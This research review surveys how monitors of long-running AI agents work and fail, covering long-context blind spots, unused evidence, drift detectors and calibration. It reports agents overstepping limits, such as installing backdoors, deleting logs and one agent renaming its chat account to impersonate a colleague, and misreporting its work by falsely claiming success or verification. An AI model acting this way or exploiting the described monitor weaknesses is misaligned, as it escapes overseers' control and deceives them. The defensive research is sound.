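Long inputs can also make harmless behaviour look suspicious. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, observed this in inputs of only tens of thousands of tokens. In their test, an agent reads a user's emails to find out what she owes her friends and then makes the payments. A monitor reads the trajectory and rates it from 1 (not suspicious) to 5.

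Each harmful trajectory has a harmless counterpart that differs only in the violation. In one type of test, the user asks the agent to pay the logistics lead, and a file identifies that person as Jake. The agent pays Jake in the harmless version and Olivia in the harmful one. The monitor has to retain the information in the file to tell them apart, because a payment to Olivia isn't suspicious by itself.

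Yang and colleagues measure the suspicion gap, the average score of harmful trajectories minus that of harmless ones:

$$\Delta = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a general instruction to look for concerning behaviour, the gap between its scores for harmful and harmless trajectories shrank to nearly zero in trajectories of more than 50,000 tokens. The paper also reports that beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave harmless trajectories higher scores than harmful ones. A gap of zero alone doesn't show whether a monitor gives every trajectory a high score or a low one, and the paper doesn't convert the scores into a false positive rate at a fixed threshold.

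This result is compatible with the higher miss rates Martin and Roger found. If a monitor fails to use the decisive evidence, its default answer determines which error it makes. Martin and Roger had adjusted their prompts to make false alarms rare on clean transcripts, so this failure would mostly cause misses. The tasks and models also differed, so the comparison can't establish a cause.

Yang and colleagues improved the separation by having one model read the full trajectory and list the relevant facts in a ledger, and a second model judge only the ledger. For Sonnet 4.5, this raised the suspicion gap above 1.5 points for most types of violation, even beyond 50,000 tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the weakest of the seven models, gained little on the more complex tasks.

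Shortening the input may not be the only reason the ledger helped. The first model received a different prompt for each type of violation, which told it what kind of facts to extract, while the standard monitor received only general instructions. Testing a standard monitor with the same hints would have shown how much of the gain came from dividing the work.

The ledger's neutral wording also prevented refusals. With the standard prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused every case of one type of violation below 40,000 tokens and at least 80% of longer ones. But the neutral wording also meant that the second model sometimes failed to recognise a harmful pattern from the plain list of facts.

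### Is the evidence missing or unused?

A monitor can miss a failure because the evidence is outside its view, or because it doesn't use evidence it can see. Suppose a monitor can read only the latest 200,000 tokens of a million-token session. If a user's permission is equally likely to appear anywhere in the session, there is an 80% chance that it is out of view by the end, and better reasoning can't recover it. By contrast, the obvious commands in the context rot study were in view. Martin and Roger report that the models could identify them if the transcript ended right after the command, so the models had failed to use evidence they could recognise.

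Alfano and colleagues and others usually report only the combined error, but Xu separates its parts. The shortfall of a monitor's balanced accuracy (BA) from 100% is the sum of three terms:

$$1-\mathrm{BA} = \underbrace{\tfrac12(1-\mathrm{TV})}_{\text{missing from the input}} + \underbrace{\tfrac12(\mathrm{TV}-\mathrm{TV}_{\mathcal H})}_{\text{needs unavailable knowledge}} + \underbrace{\tfrac12(1+\mathrm{TV}_{\mathcal H})-\mathrm{BA}}_{\text{unused}}.$$

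TV is again the total variation distance between normal and failing inputs, and $\mathrm{TV}_{\mathcal H}$ is the largest separation a monitor with a given amount of background knowledge could achieve.

To measure the unused part, Xu asked nine language models whether a service had shown a customer someone else's data. In the easiest version, every leaked value was of the wrong type, such as a blood group in place of a delivery address, so the evidence was fully visible. A 20-line program scored 100% on this version, while the models averaged 60.9%.

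Adding one sentence with an instruction to check the type of value raised the average accuracy of seven models from 58.9% to 83.8%. Such an instruction can help a monitor use evidence only if the input contains it. In a control where leaked and correct values had the same distribution, the same sentence left accuracy at about 50%.

The control needed a second run of the same request with the other customers' data changed. If the answer also changed, it depended on data it shouldn't have used. The models scored 90.0% when they were given both runs and explicitly told to compare them, 65.8% when they were given both runs without that instruction, and 50.4% when they had to imagine the second run.

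The choice of what to judge can cause the same problem as a missing instruction. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor by its view, its scoring times and its scoring rule. In the paper's prompt-injection tests, both harmful and harmless trajectories contain a malicious instruction in a tool result. The agent follows it in the harmful ones and refuses it in the harmless ones.

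Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUROC of 0.99 on these tests, while monitors that judged the content of the conversation reached only 0.52. Some of the content-based monitors read only messages from the user and tools, not the agent's response. Another read the full conversation but scored the intent of the requests rather than the response.

Comparing monitors that see different parts of a model's transcript can show where the evidence is. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra, according to a passage quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*. One monitor received the inputs and the model's reasoning, another received the inputs, outputs and tool calls, and a third received all of these. If only the monitor without the reasoning misses a case, the evidence was probably in the reasoning. If only the monitor with everything misses it, the evidence was available but the monitor didn't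 use it.

*How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* reports that current monitors often detect sabotage better when they see less of an agent's reasoning and actions.

Extra history can also make the model doing the task less accurate. In 100-turn tests in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model had to track a changing state. Its accuracy collapsed within about 20 turns when it had the full conversation history, but held up when it had a verified summary of the state. The summary also spared the model from having to derive the state, so context length alone doesn't explain the difference. None of the monitors tested gave a reliable early warning across models. The coherence of the answers barely changed, and their stability rose as accuracy fell.

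Models differ in how well they use evidence as sessions get longer. Xu repeated the data-leak test with sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Without a second run, average accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length, because a single run did not contain the evidence. When given both runs and told to compare them, five of seven models stayed about as accurate or improved as sessions got longer. The other two, which had been nearly perfect on short sessions, lost up to 39 percentage points.

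## What must a monitor of a long-running agent know beyond the current step?

A monitor of a long-running agent must know which task the user authorised, what the agent may do now, what it has already done, what its stored notes are based on, and what has changed outside its view. The current step rarely shows any of this. Some of it is earlier in the transcript and some is outside it. A few failures don't show in any single transcript.

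### The hidden state of an agent

A monitor must know the authorised task, a latent context that changes the meaning of every step. Reading a payroll file is ordinary if the user asked for a salary report, but worrying if the user asked for help with a broken login page. The monitor can't always take the task from the agent's own instructions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In ten of them, the original error was a faulty handover, typically a manager agent giving its team a garbled or substituted task. The team could follow that task perfectly and still not answer the user's question, so the monitor needs the user's original request.

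Permissions can end while the task continues. A user may withdraw an approval, or a company may change its policy during a run. An action that needed the old approval looks the same before and after the change.

A monitor also needs a record of completed actions, because paying the same invoice twice is an error. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that agents restored from a saved checkpoint can repeat completed actions, including payments. The restored agent's memory has no record of the first payment, so a monitor that relies on that memory will miss the duplicate.

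Agents on long tasks store notes and summarise old material, and later sessions start from these notes and summaries. A stored note can be intact and still be wrong. For example, "the customer approved the refund" looks the same whether the customer approved it or an earlier session guessed that they had. In 74 of the 95 failed runs, agents kept an error in their working state and reused it.

People and other programs can change files, prices and passwords without leaving a trace in the transcript. The software that runs the agents can also intervene. Wang and colleagues examined 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system with a coordinating agent and several helpers. They found that in 26 of the runs, the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of those, the software running the agents then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The people who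 labelled the runs had blamed a helper in 21 of these 25.

#### One harmless action and one harmless-looking failure

*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which the same action can be harmless or a failure, depending on an earlier step. An agent repairing a failed deployment selects an unreviewed version of a program and later sends live traffic to it. The task permits each action on its own but forbids sending live traffic to an unreviewed version.

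The last action is harmless if the agent recorded a review beforehand, and a failure if it skipped the review. To a monitor that can't see the review, the action looks suspicious even when it is harmless. Suppose one agent in 20 skips the review. The action is identical in all 20 cases, so no alarm threshold can separate the failure from the rest. A monitor that sees only the last action can either flag every case, with 19 false alarms for each real failure, or flag none and miss every failure.

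Wang and colleagues describe a failed run in which most steps look harmless. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and then sent the question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for a reply.

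Waiting for a reply is normal, and each report looked much like the one before. The length of the wait is a clue, as it was with the hung backup, but only the earlier steps show that the question went to the wrong person and that the agent changed a user account without permission.

### Comparing a run with its task

He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, tested whether scores for individual steps can reveal that an agent has left its task. They created 108 pairs of short runs on operating-system tasks. Both runs in a pair start the same way, but in one the agent then drifts into installing a backdoor, copying data out, securing lasting access or deleting logs, using only legitimate tools.

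Three language models scored every step on nine measures, including how complex a command looked, how much it changed the system and how well it fitted the agent's role. The best of the 27 resulting scores, with an AUROC of 0.735, was Llama-3-8B's judgement of whether a command acted on files or other targets that had already appeared in the recent history, so even this "step-level" score used some memory. Scores for command complexity alone were close to chance, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.56.

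The averages don't show how much results varied between attacks. GPT-4o-mini's general judgement of whether a step was malicious had an AUROC of 0.98 on backdoors but only 0.46 on attempts to secure lasting access.

He and colleagues then had the models rate each step for role deviation (exceeding the agent's assigned duties), goal deviation (pursuing a different objective) and evidence deviation (taking an action that nothing the agent has observed supports). They combined the three ratings, $r$, $g$ and $e$, into a distance, $\sqrt{r^2+g^2+e^2}$, and scored the whole run by the 95th percentile of these distances. The AUROC was now between 0.97 and 0.99 for all three models.

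The two results aren't directly comparable. The step test labels every step of a drifting run as anomalous, including the opening steps that match its normal partner. If half of the steps came before the drift, a detector that recognised every drifting step and gave all other steps the same score would have an AUROC of only

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75.$$

The test on whole runs only requires the score to show that a run drifts somewhere.

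Ratings of role deviation alone reached 0.92 to 0.98 on whole runs, but a similar role measure reached only 0.55 to 0.62 in the step test. The prompts for the two measures differ, but the size of the gap suggests much of the improvement came from scoring runs instead of steps. A fairer comparison would combine each of the 27 step scores over a run in the same way.

#### How the online monitor works

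These ratings cover completed runs. For an agent that is still working, He and colleagues built a monitor called RGE, after role, goal and evidence. It works as follows:

1. Before the run starts, a language model turns the user's request into a list of things to complete. Each item includes the evidence that would show it is done.
2. After every step, a language model reads the task, the earlier steps, the new action and its result, and the monitor's memory. It fills in fixed fields, such as whether the action fits the role, whether it widens the scope, and which items it may have completed.
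3. Fixed rules update the memory. An item counts as done only if the step meets set criteria, so an agent that merely claims to have checked something makes no progress in the monitor's record.
4. Further rules turn the fields and the memory into role, goal and evidence deviations between 0 and 1.
5. The monitor combines the deviations into a score for the step, $u_t$, and adds it to a running total, $s_t$:

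$$u_t = \alpha_r r_t + \alpha_g g_t + \alpha_e e_t + 0.25\,\phi_t, \qquad s_t = \gamma s_{t-1} + u_t.$$

The three weights $\alpha$ add up to 1. The extra term $\phi_t$ raises the score for runs that are moderately wrong in every respect. It is zero unless all three deviations exceed 0.40. Otherwise, each deviation is converted to a fraction of the distance from 0.40 to 1, and $\phi_t$ is the geometric mean of the three fractions. If all three deviations are 0.7, each fraction is 0.5, so $\phi_t = 0.5$ and the step's score rises from 0.70 to 0.825.

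The monitor raises an alarm if $u_t$ or $s_t$ crosses its threshold. Fixed rules based on the trend of the total and a moving average of recent scores can also trigger an alarm.

The running total is like a CUSUM, but it shrinks by a fixed fraction at each step instead of subtracting a fixed allowance. With $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, the total for a harmless run with a steady score of 0.05 levels off at 0.5, so length alone doesn't push the total over its threshold. But after 50 steps only 0.5% of a deviation remains in the total, so anything that must count for longer has to be in the monitor's memory of the task.

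Because the language model only fills in fields, an engineer can repeat the later calculations and see which deviation caused an alarm. If the model fills in a field wrongly, those calculations use the wrong value.

When the user changes the task, the monitor starts again with a new list and an empty memory. It has to know about the change, or it will treat the new work as drift. He and colleagues also assume that the monitor receives a clean record of actions and results, and leave changes made outside that record to future work.

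#### How well it worked

The main test had 248 runs based on 80 tasks, which covered desktop work, questions about company accounts and queries to a clinical database. Of these runs, 80 were faithful to the task and 81 drifted from it. The other 87 were "pseudo-consistent", meaning that their steps looked like progress but the agent left part of the task undone, relied on weak evidence or continued after finishing.

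He and colleagues report F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of failures caught) and is 100% only when both are 100%. With GPT-4o or Qwen3.5-9B filling in the fields, F1 on drifting runs was above 93% in all three domains. Benign coverage, the share of faithful runs with no alarm at any step, was at least 95.8%.

That lowest figure corresponds to one false alarm in 24 desktop runs, which is compatible with an actual false positive rate anywhere from 0.1% to 21% of runs. The runs also averaged only 7.9 steps, and an agent that works for thousands of steps gives the monitor far more chances to raise a false alarm.

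A separate check provides good evidence that the monitor uses the task. He et al. left a run unchanged but changed the task the monitor compared it with. A detector that used only the steps would have given the run the same score each time. With Qwen3.5-9B, the score distinguished wrong tasks from right ones with an AUROC of 0.991 for desktop work, 0.999 for company accounts and 0.962 for clinical queries.

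Pseudo-consistent runs were much harder, with a median F1 of 18.2% and a range from 0% to 98.4% across the nine combinations of domain and model. Results were best for desktop work, where finishing a task usually changes something visible and extra work stands out. In the other two domains the agent mostly reads and reasons, so useful checking and pointless checking look similar.

He and colleagues argue that no monitor could reliably tell them apart without more information about when a task is complete. Low scores don't establish this, since a monitor can also score poorly by failing to use evidence it has. On the same desktop runs, F1 was 98.4% with GPT-4o and 74.5% with Qwen3.5-9B, so the choice of model also matters.

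#### Does more context help by itself?

He and colleagues also adapted several existing monitors to their test. R-Judge received a single step in one version and three steps in another, while AgentAuditor received the complete record after the run. F1 on pseudo-consistent runs stayed near zero for all three setups. Another monitor, MAS-Shield, caught many of these runs but also flagged all but 3.4% of faithful runs. It judged one step at a time, so long context can't explain its false alarms.

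They conclude that extra history helps only if the monitor knows which task the history should match. The comparison partly supports this. Wider context didn't make up for the lack of a task representation, but the monitors that lacked one were designed to find safety violations, and RGE also had little success with pseudo-consistent runs outside desktop work.

It is also uncertain how much each part of RGE contributes. Removing the role deviation lowered F1 from 95.8% to 88.9% on drifting desktop runs, and removing the evidence deviation lowered it from 74.5% to 65.3% on pseudo-consistent desktop runs. With 24 drifting runs, a few different verdicts could produce a drop as large as the first.

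### Three ways to summarise a trajectory

RGE keeps a written list of what the task requires. Other monitors learn from examples what to extract from a trajectory.

*TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compresses the whole trajectory into 16 learned vectors, which guide a second model as it judges the original trajectory. The paper compares this method with MAGE, a monitor that updates a memory during the run and so has to decide what to keep before it can see which details matter later. On the LongSafety benchmark, TRACE's safety rate fell from about 79% to 76% as the context grew to more than 8,000 words, while MAGE's fell from about 78% to 55%. However, TRACE must reread the trajectory each time it checks a running agent. Even the longest contexts tested were also far shorter than the 800,000-token transcripts in which Martin and Roger found many more misses.

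TrajAD is a small language model trained to decide whether a trajectory is anomalous and to find the first wrong step. Finding that step would let an agent return to the point before the error instead of starting again. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the training examples by inserting errors into correct runs. In some of these examples, the agent loops or continues after the task is done, which a monitor can recognise only if it keeps track of what the agent has already done. TrajAD identified the right step and roughly described the error in 53.75% of cases, compared with less than 10% for models without this training. The test errors were also artificial, so accuracy on real failures could differ.

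Trajectory Guard is a recurrent network that checks whether a plan fits its task. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.96 for plans of two to five steps and 0.87 for plans of 11 or more, and attributes the decline to the network's fixed-size memory of 128 numbers. The Iris Cyber Probe has a state of the same size and raised few false alarms in sessions of up to a million tokens. But the probe only has to recognise signs of misuse, whereas Trajectory Guard has to reconstruct the whole plan from its memory, which requires much more information.

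### Evidence that agents had and ignored

In many failed runs, the evidence a monitor needs is already in the transcript. Wang and colleagues used a language model to read each of the 95 failed runs in full and trace the earliest error that led to the failure. In the 88 runs where they could measure positions, the median error occurred 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run's length.

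In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the transcript contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), an agent had received this evidence but didn't act on it. No agent mentioned the evidence in 41 of these 60 runs, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. For example, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

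A monitor that reads the evidence independently might therefore catch many failures that the agents miss, though 72% isn't an estimate of how many. Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, and successful runs may contain similar contradictions that don't matter. Without those runs, nobody can calculate how many false alarms such a monitor would raise.

The annotations also lack a check by human readers, although a partial one is available for 88 of the runs, in which people had earlier marked the step they considered decisive. The language model placed the original error within one step of that mark in 59% of these runs. It placed the error earlier than the mark in 37 runs, often because the plan already contained the wrong assumption that the marked step acted on.

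An agent, tool or checker flagged something wrong in 29 runs, and some response followed in 34, usually a new plan or another attempt. None of these responses fully removed the error. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it, and the problem came back in a different form. A monitor that sees the new action could wrongly conclude that the agents have recovered.

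Restoring the agents to an earlier state wouldn't always help either. Wang and colleagues judged from the transcripts that it would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, they judged that the agents would have repeated the fault because it was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping. Nobody reran the agents with the repair in place to check these judgements.

### When the full history of actions is not enough

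A monitor can have a complete, ordered record of an agent's actions and still not know what the agent was permitted to do. Zhu and Wang studied this problem in October 2026 with a system that checks an agent's plans and actions before they take effect. A person first approves a structured contract that lists the permitted sequences of actions, forbidden states, available resources and outstanding obligations. Whenever the agent adds or changes a subgoal, it must supply evidence that the new plan stays within the contract. The system checks each external action again just before carrying it out.

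The evidence also includes version numbers for the policy and for relevant facts about the outside world. If either version changes, the old evidence becomes invalid and the agent has to stop until the system rechecks its plan. The checker can therefore detect an outside change even if the agent's transcript doesn't mention it.

Zhu and Wang wrote 48 pairs of cases, each with a harmless version and one that drifts outside the contract. They compared the full system with simpler checks:

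| What the check uses | Drifted cases stopped in advance | Cases that reached a forbidden state |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted actions | 4 of 48 | 33 |
| Declared purpose of each step | 9 of 48 | 33 |
| Final state | 4 of 48 | 33, all detected afterwards |
| Full history and planned continuation | 37 of 48 | 0 |
| Full system | 48 of 48 | 0 |

All the checks let the 48 harmless cases finish. The history check was a strong baseline because it received every earlier action, the current state, the planned actions and the rules about permitted sequences. It prevented every forbidden state but let through 11 drifted cases, which broke the contract without changing the sequence of actions.

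Five of the 11 used resources outside the approved scope. For example, a recovery step might use a permitted tool on every account instead of one. Another five relied on evidence that was valid when the system approved the plan but had since gone out of date. In the last case, the agent combined the results of separate subgoals without evidence that the combination was allowed.

The full system's perfect score is weak evidence of how often it would succeed in practice, because Zhu and Wang designed both the violations and the checks. The comparison is more useful for showing which information a monitor needs to detect each kind of violation. The system also depends on every external action passing through the checkpoint and on someone being able to express the task as a structured contract. Their implementation accepts at most 64 actions in a planned continuation, which is short for an agent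 that works over thousands of steps.

### What a single transcript cannot settle

A monitor can detect some failures only by comparing two runs. To decide whether an agent behaves differently when it believes someone is watching, the monitor has to compare the agent's behaviour with and without that belief. Detecting a leak between customers also requires a comparison, because an answer may look ordinary and still depend on another customer's data.

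Xu's data-leak test, described in the previous section, separates the three parts of a monitor's loss with three versions that vary how the leaked value compares with the customer's own. In the first, both values are drawn at random from the same pool, so the transcript contains no clue. In the second, the leaked value is always one particular value from the normal pool, such as a certain address. A monitor that knew whose address it was would catch every leak, but knowing what addresses look like wouldn't help. In the third, the leaked value is the wrong type.

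| Leaked value | Best possible accuracy | Average of the language models | Missing from the input | Needs unavailable knowledge | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn like the customer's own | 50% | 50.6% | 50 points | 0 | about 0 |
| One particular normal value | 100% | 49.8% | 0 | 50 points | about 0 |
| Wrong type | 100% | 60.9% | 0 | 0 | 39.1 points |

Versions with similar accuracy can therefore need different remedies. In the second version, a record of which address belongs to which customer would solve the problem, as a current list of permissions could for an agent. In the third, the monitor already has all the information it needs. Larger or stronger models didn't clearly use that information better, but Xu tested only nine models, too few to detect anything but a strong relationship.

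A monitor may still fail to use the missing information when given it. When six models received the customer's true stored value, they averaged 68.2%, and one scored 49%. With an added rule to compare that value with the one in the answer, all six scored 100%.

If no stored value is available, the alternative is to actually perform the second run described earlier, with the other customers' data changed. When Xu asked models to imagine that run instead, the imagined value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess among the four possible values. The models usually repeated the value they had already seen. When the evidence couldn't settle the question and the models were allowed to answer that they couldn't verify it, they did so only 12.6% of the time.

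#### The cost of running it again

A second run is harder to interpret when an agent's behaviour varies by itself. If a monitor flags any difference between the runs, its false positive rate equals the chance that two harmless runs differ. Suppose a monitor compares 20 parts of a run, and each varies harmlessly 5% of the time. If the parts vary independently, the monitor will flag

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

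of harmless pairs.

Comparing fewer parts reduces these false alarms but misses failures in the parts left out. When Xu told models to compare only the requested piece of information, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that piece and flagged 0.9% of harmless cases, but they caught only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. When they compared everything, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but flagged 75.7% of harmless cases. An engineer therefore has to decide beforehand which parts should stay the same.

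Several reruns help when a single rerun might miss the leak by chance. With four possible values, two runs draw the same value a quarter of the time, which hides the leak and limits accuracy to 87.5%. Four runs raise the limit to 99.2%. The models came within a percentage point of both limits when they compared only the requested value.

The method also worked less consistently on a second kind of failure. Xu tested for sycophancy, in which a model's verdict follows the user's stated opinion, by running the same question again with the opposite opinion. With both runs and the comparison rule, the monitors averaged 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o scored 99% without the rule and 89% with it.

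Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, the two models that declined in the longer data-leak sessions, were barely better than chance at 64 turns, even with both runs and the rule. Xu found nothing in the short-session results that predicted which two would fail.

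## How should monitors be built, calibrated and tested when part of the state is hidden?

Engineers should log as much of the hidden state as possible, estimate the rest from history, and score each step against that estimate. They should set the alarm threshold using whole normal sessions instead of single steps. Each of these measures has a drawback, usually a need for more data or slower detection, and none of them helps detect a failure that does not affect the monitor's input.

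### Log the context that can be logged

Recording a variable is usually easier and more reliable than inferring it. If the example server logs every mode change, the monitor can use the log to determine whether a backup is running. For an AI agent, the most useful entries are the user's original request, current permissions, and completed external actions.

In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a language model called the classifier approves or blocks actions that would otherwise need the user's permission. Pushing code can be routine if the repository is private but leaks the code if it is public. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how engineers gave the classifier the repository's visibility and current state, including any unsaved work that a command would destroy.

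The classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks from the safety organisation Apollo Research then fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic's engineers never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The engineers also added explicit rules about handling data, so the extra context may not explain the whole gain.

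A log takes work to maintain, and a wrong entry can mislead the monitor. The entries should therefore come from the system that controls the context, such as the permission server, not from the agent's own notes.

### Estimate the rest and score against the estimate

If some context can't be logged, the monitor needs a belief state or a learned substitute. Either one requires data from normal operation in every mode the system is likely to enter.

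A model that is still updated after deployment can learn to treat a fault as normal. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, studied forecasting models that correct themselves using their recent errors. The correction absorbed a lasting change within one forecast length (96 steps), while the errors of an uncorrected copy stayed high. Running a frozen copy beside the updated model preserves this error signal, but it requires a second set of forecasts and produces more alarms about harmless drift.

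Some modes are also harder to predict than others. Once the server's monitor is confident that a backup is running, its average surprise is 0.59 per step, compared with 0.13 in a long quiet spell and about 0.2 overall. A CUSUM that subtracts only the overall average would climb by almost 0.4 per step during every healthy backup, before its allowance. The monitor can avoid this by subtracting the surprise it expects under its current belief:

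$$d_t = a_t - \mathbb{E}[a_t \mid \text{history}].$$

If the model is right, $d_t$ averages zero in every mode. This score still does not detect a hung backup, so the monitor has to score duration separately.

#### Duration and order

A timer for each logged mode is enough to score duration. The engineer might time how long an agent has waited for a reply or gone without completing part of the task.

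The limit has to account for the number of backups in a session, because each one is a chance for a false alarm. The rule that flags any backup longer than 60 steps wrongly flags about 0.18% of healthy backups, but in a session with 100 of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 16%. Reducing that to 1% means raising the limit to 88 steps, so the monitor detects a hang 28 steps later.

Checking the order of events often takes very little memory. To check that each version of a program was reviewed before it received live traffic, a monitor stores one bit per version, and that bit is as useful after 10,000 steps as after ten. But someone has to write such rules. The alternative is to learn the permitted orders from examples, as stide does, and accept the false alarms this causes.

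### Set the threshold on whole sessions

A false positive rate per step doesn't determine the rate per session when steps are dependent. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by recording the highest score in each successful run and setting the threshold from those maxima, much as DEXTER does with episodes. This method allows steps within a run to depend on each other, but calibration runs and new runs must be independent draws from the same population.

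The $1/(n+1)$ rule controls the false positive rate on average over possible calibration sets. Sadhuka and colleagues instead limit the risk that a particular calibration set gives a bad threshold. To be $1-\delta$ confident that the false positive rate is at most $\alpha$, they need at least

$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

successful runs. For a 10% rate with 95% confidence, that is 29 runs. For a 1% rate, it is 299.

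When sessions vary widely in length, a single threshold can give an acceptable overall false alarm rate while flagging long normal sessions far more often than short ones. Suppose 90% of normal sessions have 50 steps, 10% have 5,000, and false alarms occur at a constant rate per step. A threshold that flags 1% of normal sessions overall will flag about 0.1% of the short ones and 9% of the long ones. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) similarly warns that the calibrated error bound of a method for stopping a language model's reasoning early doesn't carry over to tasks with different reasoning lengths.

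The engineer should therefore calibrate separately for different lengths. A monitor can't use a session's final length while the session is still running, but it can count the steps so far. It could use one threshold for the first 1,000 steps and another for later steps, each allowing false alarms in 0.5% of the normal sessions that reach those steps. By the $1/(n+1)$ rule, the later threshold requires at least 199 normal sessions longer than 1,000 steps, which may be hard to collect.

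#### An example with computer-use agents

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) applies session-level calibration to an agent that operates a desktop computer. The agent failed 71 of 361 benchmark tasks. The monitor combines six signals, including the number of tokens the agent writes, unexpected screen changes, and phrases such as "not working", and accumulates them over the run with CUSUM. With the threshold set to flag at most 10% of successful runs, it flagged 6.6% of them and caught 42.3% of failures, a median of 31 steps before the run ended.

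When Kumar and colleagues gave the agent a stronger planning model, the false positive rate tripled at the same threshold. They conclude that each new configuration needs its own calibration, which means collecting and checking new successful runs.

An agent's own report is a poor way to identify normal runs for calibration. Of the 331 runs that ended with a claim of success, 64 had failed. An engineer who trusted the claims would have calibrated on "normal" runs of which 19% were failures, and would probably have set the threshold too high.

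Failed runs were 2.4 times as long as successful ones, so Kumar and colleagues also tested an alarm that only counts steps. On held-out runs with a 10% target, their full monitor caught 41% of failures and the step counter caught 34%. At a 5% target, a similar alarm based only on token counts did slightly better than the full monitor. The full monitor caught none of the failures on media-player and document tasks, where the agent typically made a quick mistake and confidently declared success.

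### Which sequential tests tolerate memory?

A monitor that checks after every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. Sequential tests limit errors across all the checks, but their guarantees depend on assumptions about normal data.

When an engineer can model both normal and faulty behaviour, CUSUM can add up log-likelihood ratios:

$$S_t = \max\!\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \log\frac{p_1(o_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_{t-1})}{p_0(o_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_{t-1})}\right).$$

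Here $p_0$ is the forecast for normal operation and $p_1$ is the forecast under the fault. If $p_0$ is right, a threshold of $h$ gives an average wait of at least $e^h$ steps before a false alarm, even if the readings depend on each other. A threshold of 13.8 therefore gives an average wait of at least about a million steps. For a server with hidden modes, $p_0$ is computed from the belief state.

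The fault forecast is harder to calculate because it depends on when the fault began. An exact method would need a separate calculation for every possible starting step. Sun and Zou's detector needs only one because it treats the fault as present from the first step. If the fault's parameters are unknown, a second version of the detector updates its estimates after every reading. In both versions, normal readings are independent noise, so a system with ordinary memory needs a different $p_0$. Sun and Zou also cite work on detecting when a hidden Markov model enters a set of states it can't leave, which is the hung backup problem.

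Ellens and colleagues limit false alarms per window instead of the average wait. They also suggest varying the threshold with the supposed starting time of the change, so that false alarms are about equally likely for each starting time.

#### Betting against normal behaviour

Another group of tests measures evidence as a gambler's wealth. The gambler starts with 1 and bets against the hypothesis that behaviour is normal, at odds that give no expected profit if the hypothesis is true. If behaviour is normal, the chance that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$ (Ville's inequality). An alarm set at a wealth of 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of going off falsely, however long the session lasts.

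A conformal test martingale applies this idea to ranks. It compares each new score with all earlier ones and calculates

$$p_t = \frac{\#\{i<t : s_i > s_t\} + u_t}{t},$$

where $u_t$ is a random number between 0 and 1. An unusually high score gives a small $p_t$. One possible bet multiplies the wealth by $0.5/\sqrt{p_t}$, so a $p_t$ of 0.01 makes it five times as large, while a $p_t$ of 0.81 cuts it to 56%.

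The guarantee requires exchangeable scores, meaning that every reordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) combines such ranks with CUSUM, and its analysis also uses ranks that are independent before the change.

E-values are more general. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 under normal behaviour, and an e-process is a running sequence that keeps this property whenever the monitor stops. The likelihood ratio of the whole history,

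$$E_t = \frac{p_1(o_1,\dots,o_t)}{p_0(o_1,\dots,o_t)},$$

is an e-process if $p_0$ is right. It allows any kind of memory that $p_0$ describes, so e-values don't require exchangeability.

For AI agents, these probabilities have to be estimated from data. Sadhuka and colleagues estimated them from scores that a second model gave to each step, and found that a variant of the $1/\alpha$ rule exceeded its target false alarm rate on some datasets, probably because of estimation errors. They therefore kept the ratio as a score but set its threshold using whole runs. On one question-answering dataset, with a deliberately loose false alarm target of 40%, this method flagged 78% of failed runs and 31% of successful ones. Applying a fixed threshold to the step scores flagged 84% of failed runs and 60% of successful ones.

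#### A test of exchangeability flags ordinary memory

Suppose that repeating the last symbol with probability 0.9 is now the normal behaviour of the earlier coin. Saha and Ramdas (2023), in *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting*, group the symbols into pairs and bet only on the order within each mixed pair. If the sequence were exchangeable, "heads, tails" and "tails, heads" would be equally likely. But when the preceding symbol is heads, 90% of this coin's mixed pairs are "heads, tails".

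By their formula, the logarithm of the gambler's wealth grows by an average of 0.018 per step. At that rate, the wealth reaches 20, the alarm level for a 5% test, after about 160 steps even though the coin hasn't changed. This doesn't count the time needed to learn how the coin behaves.

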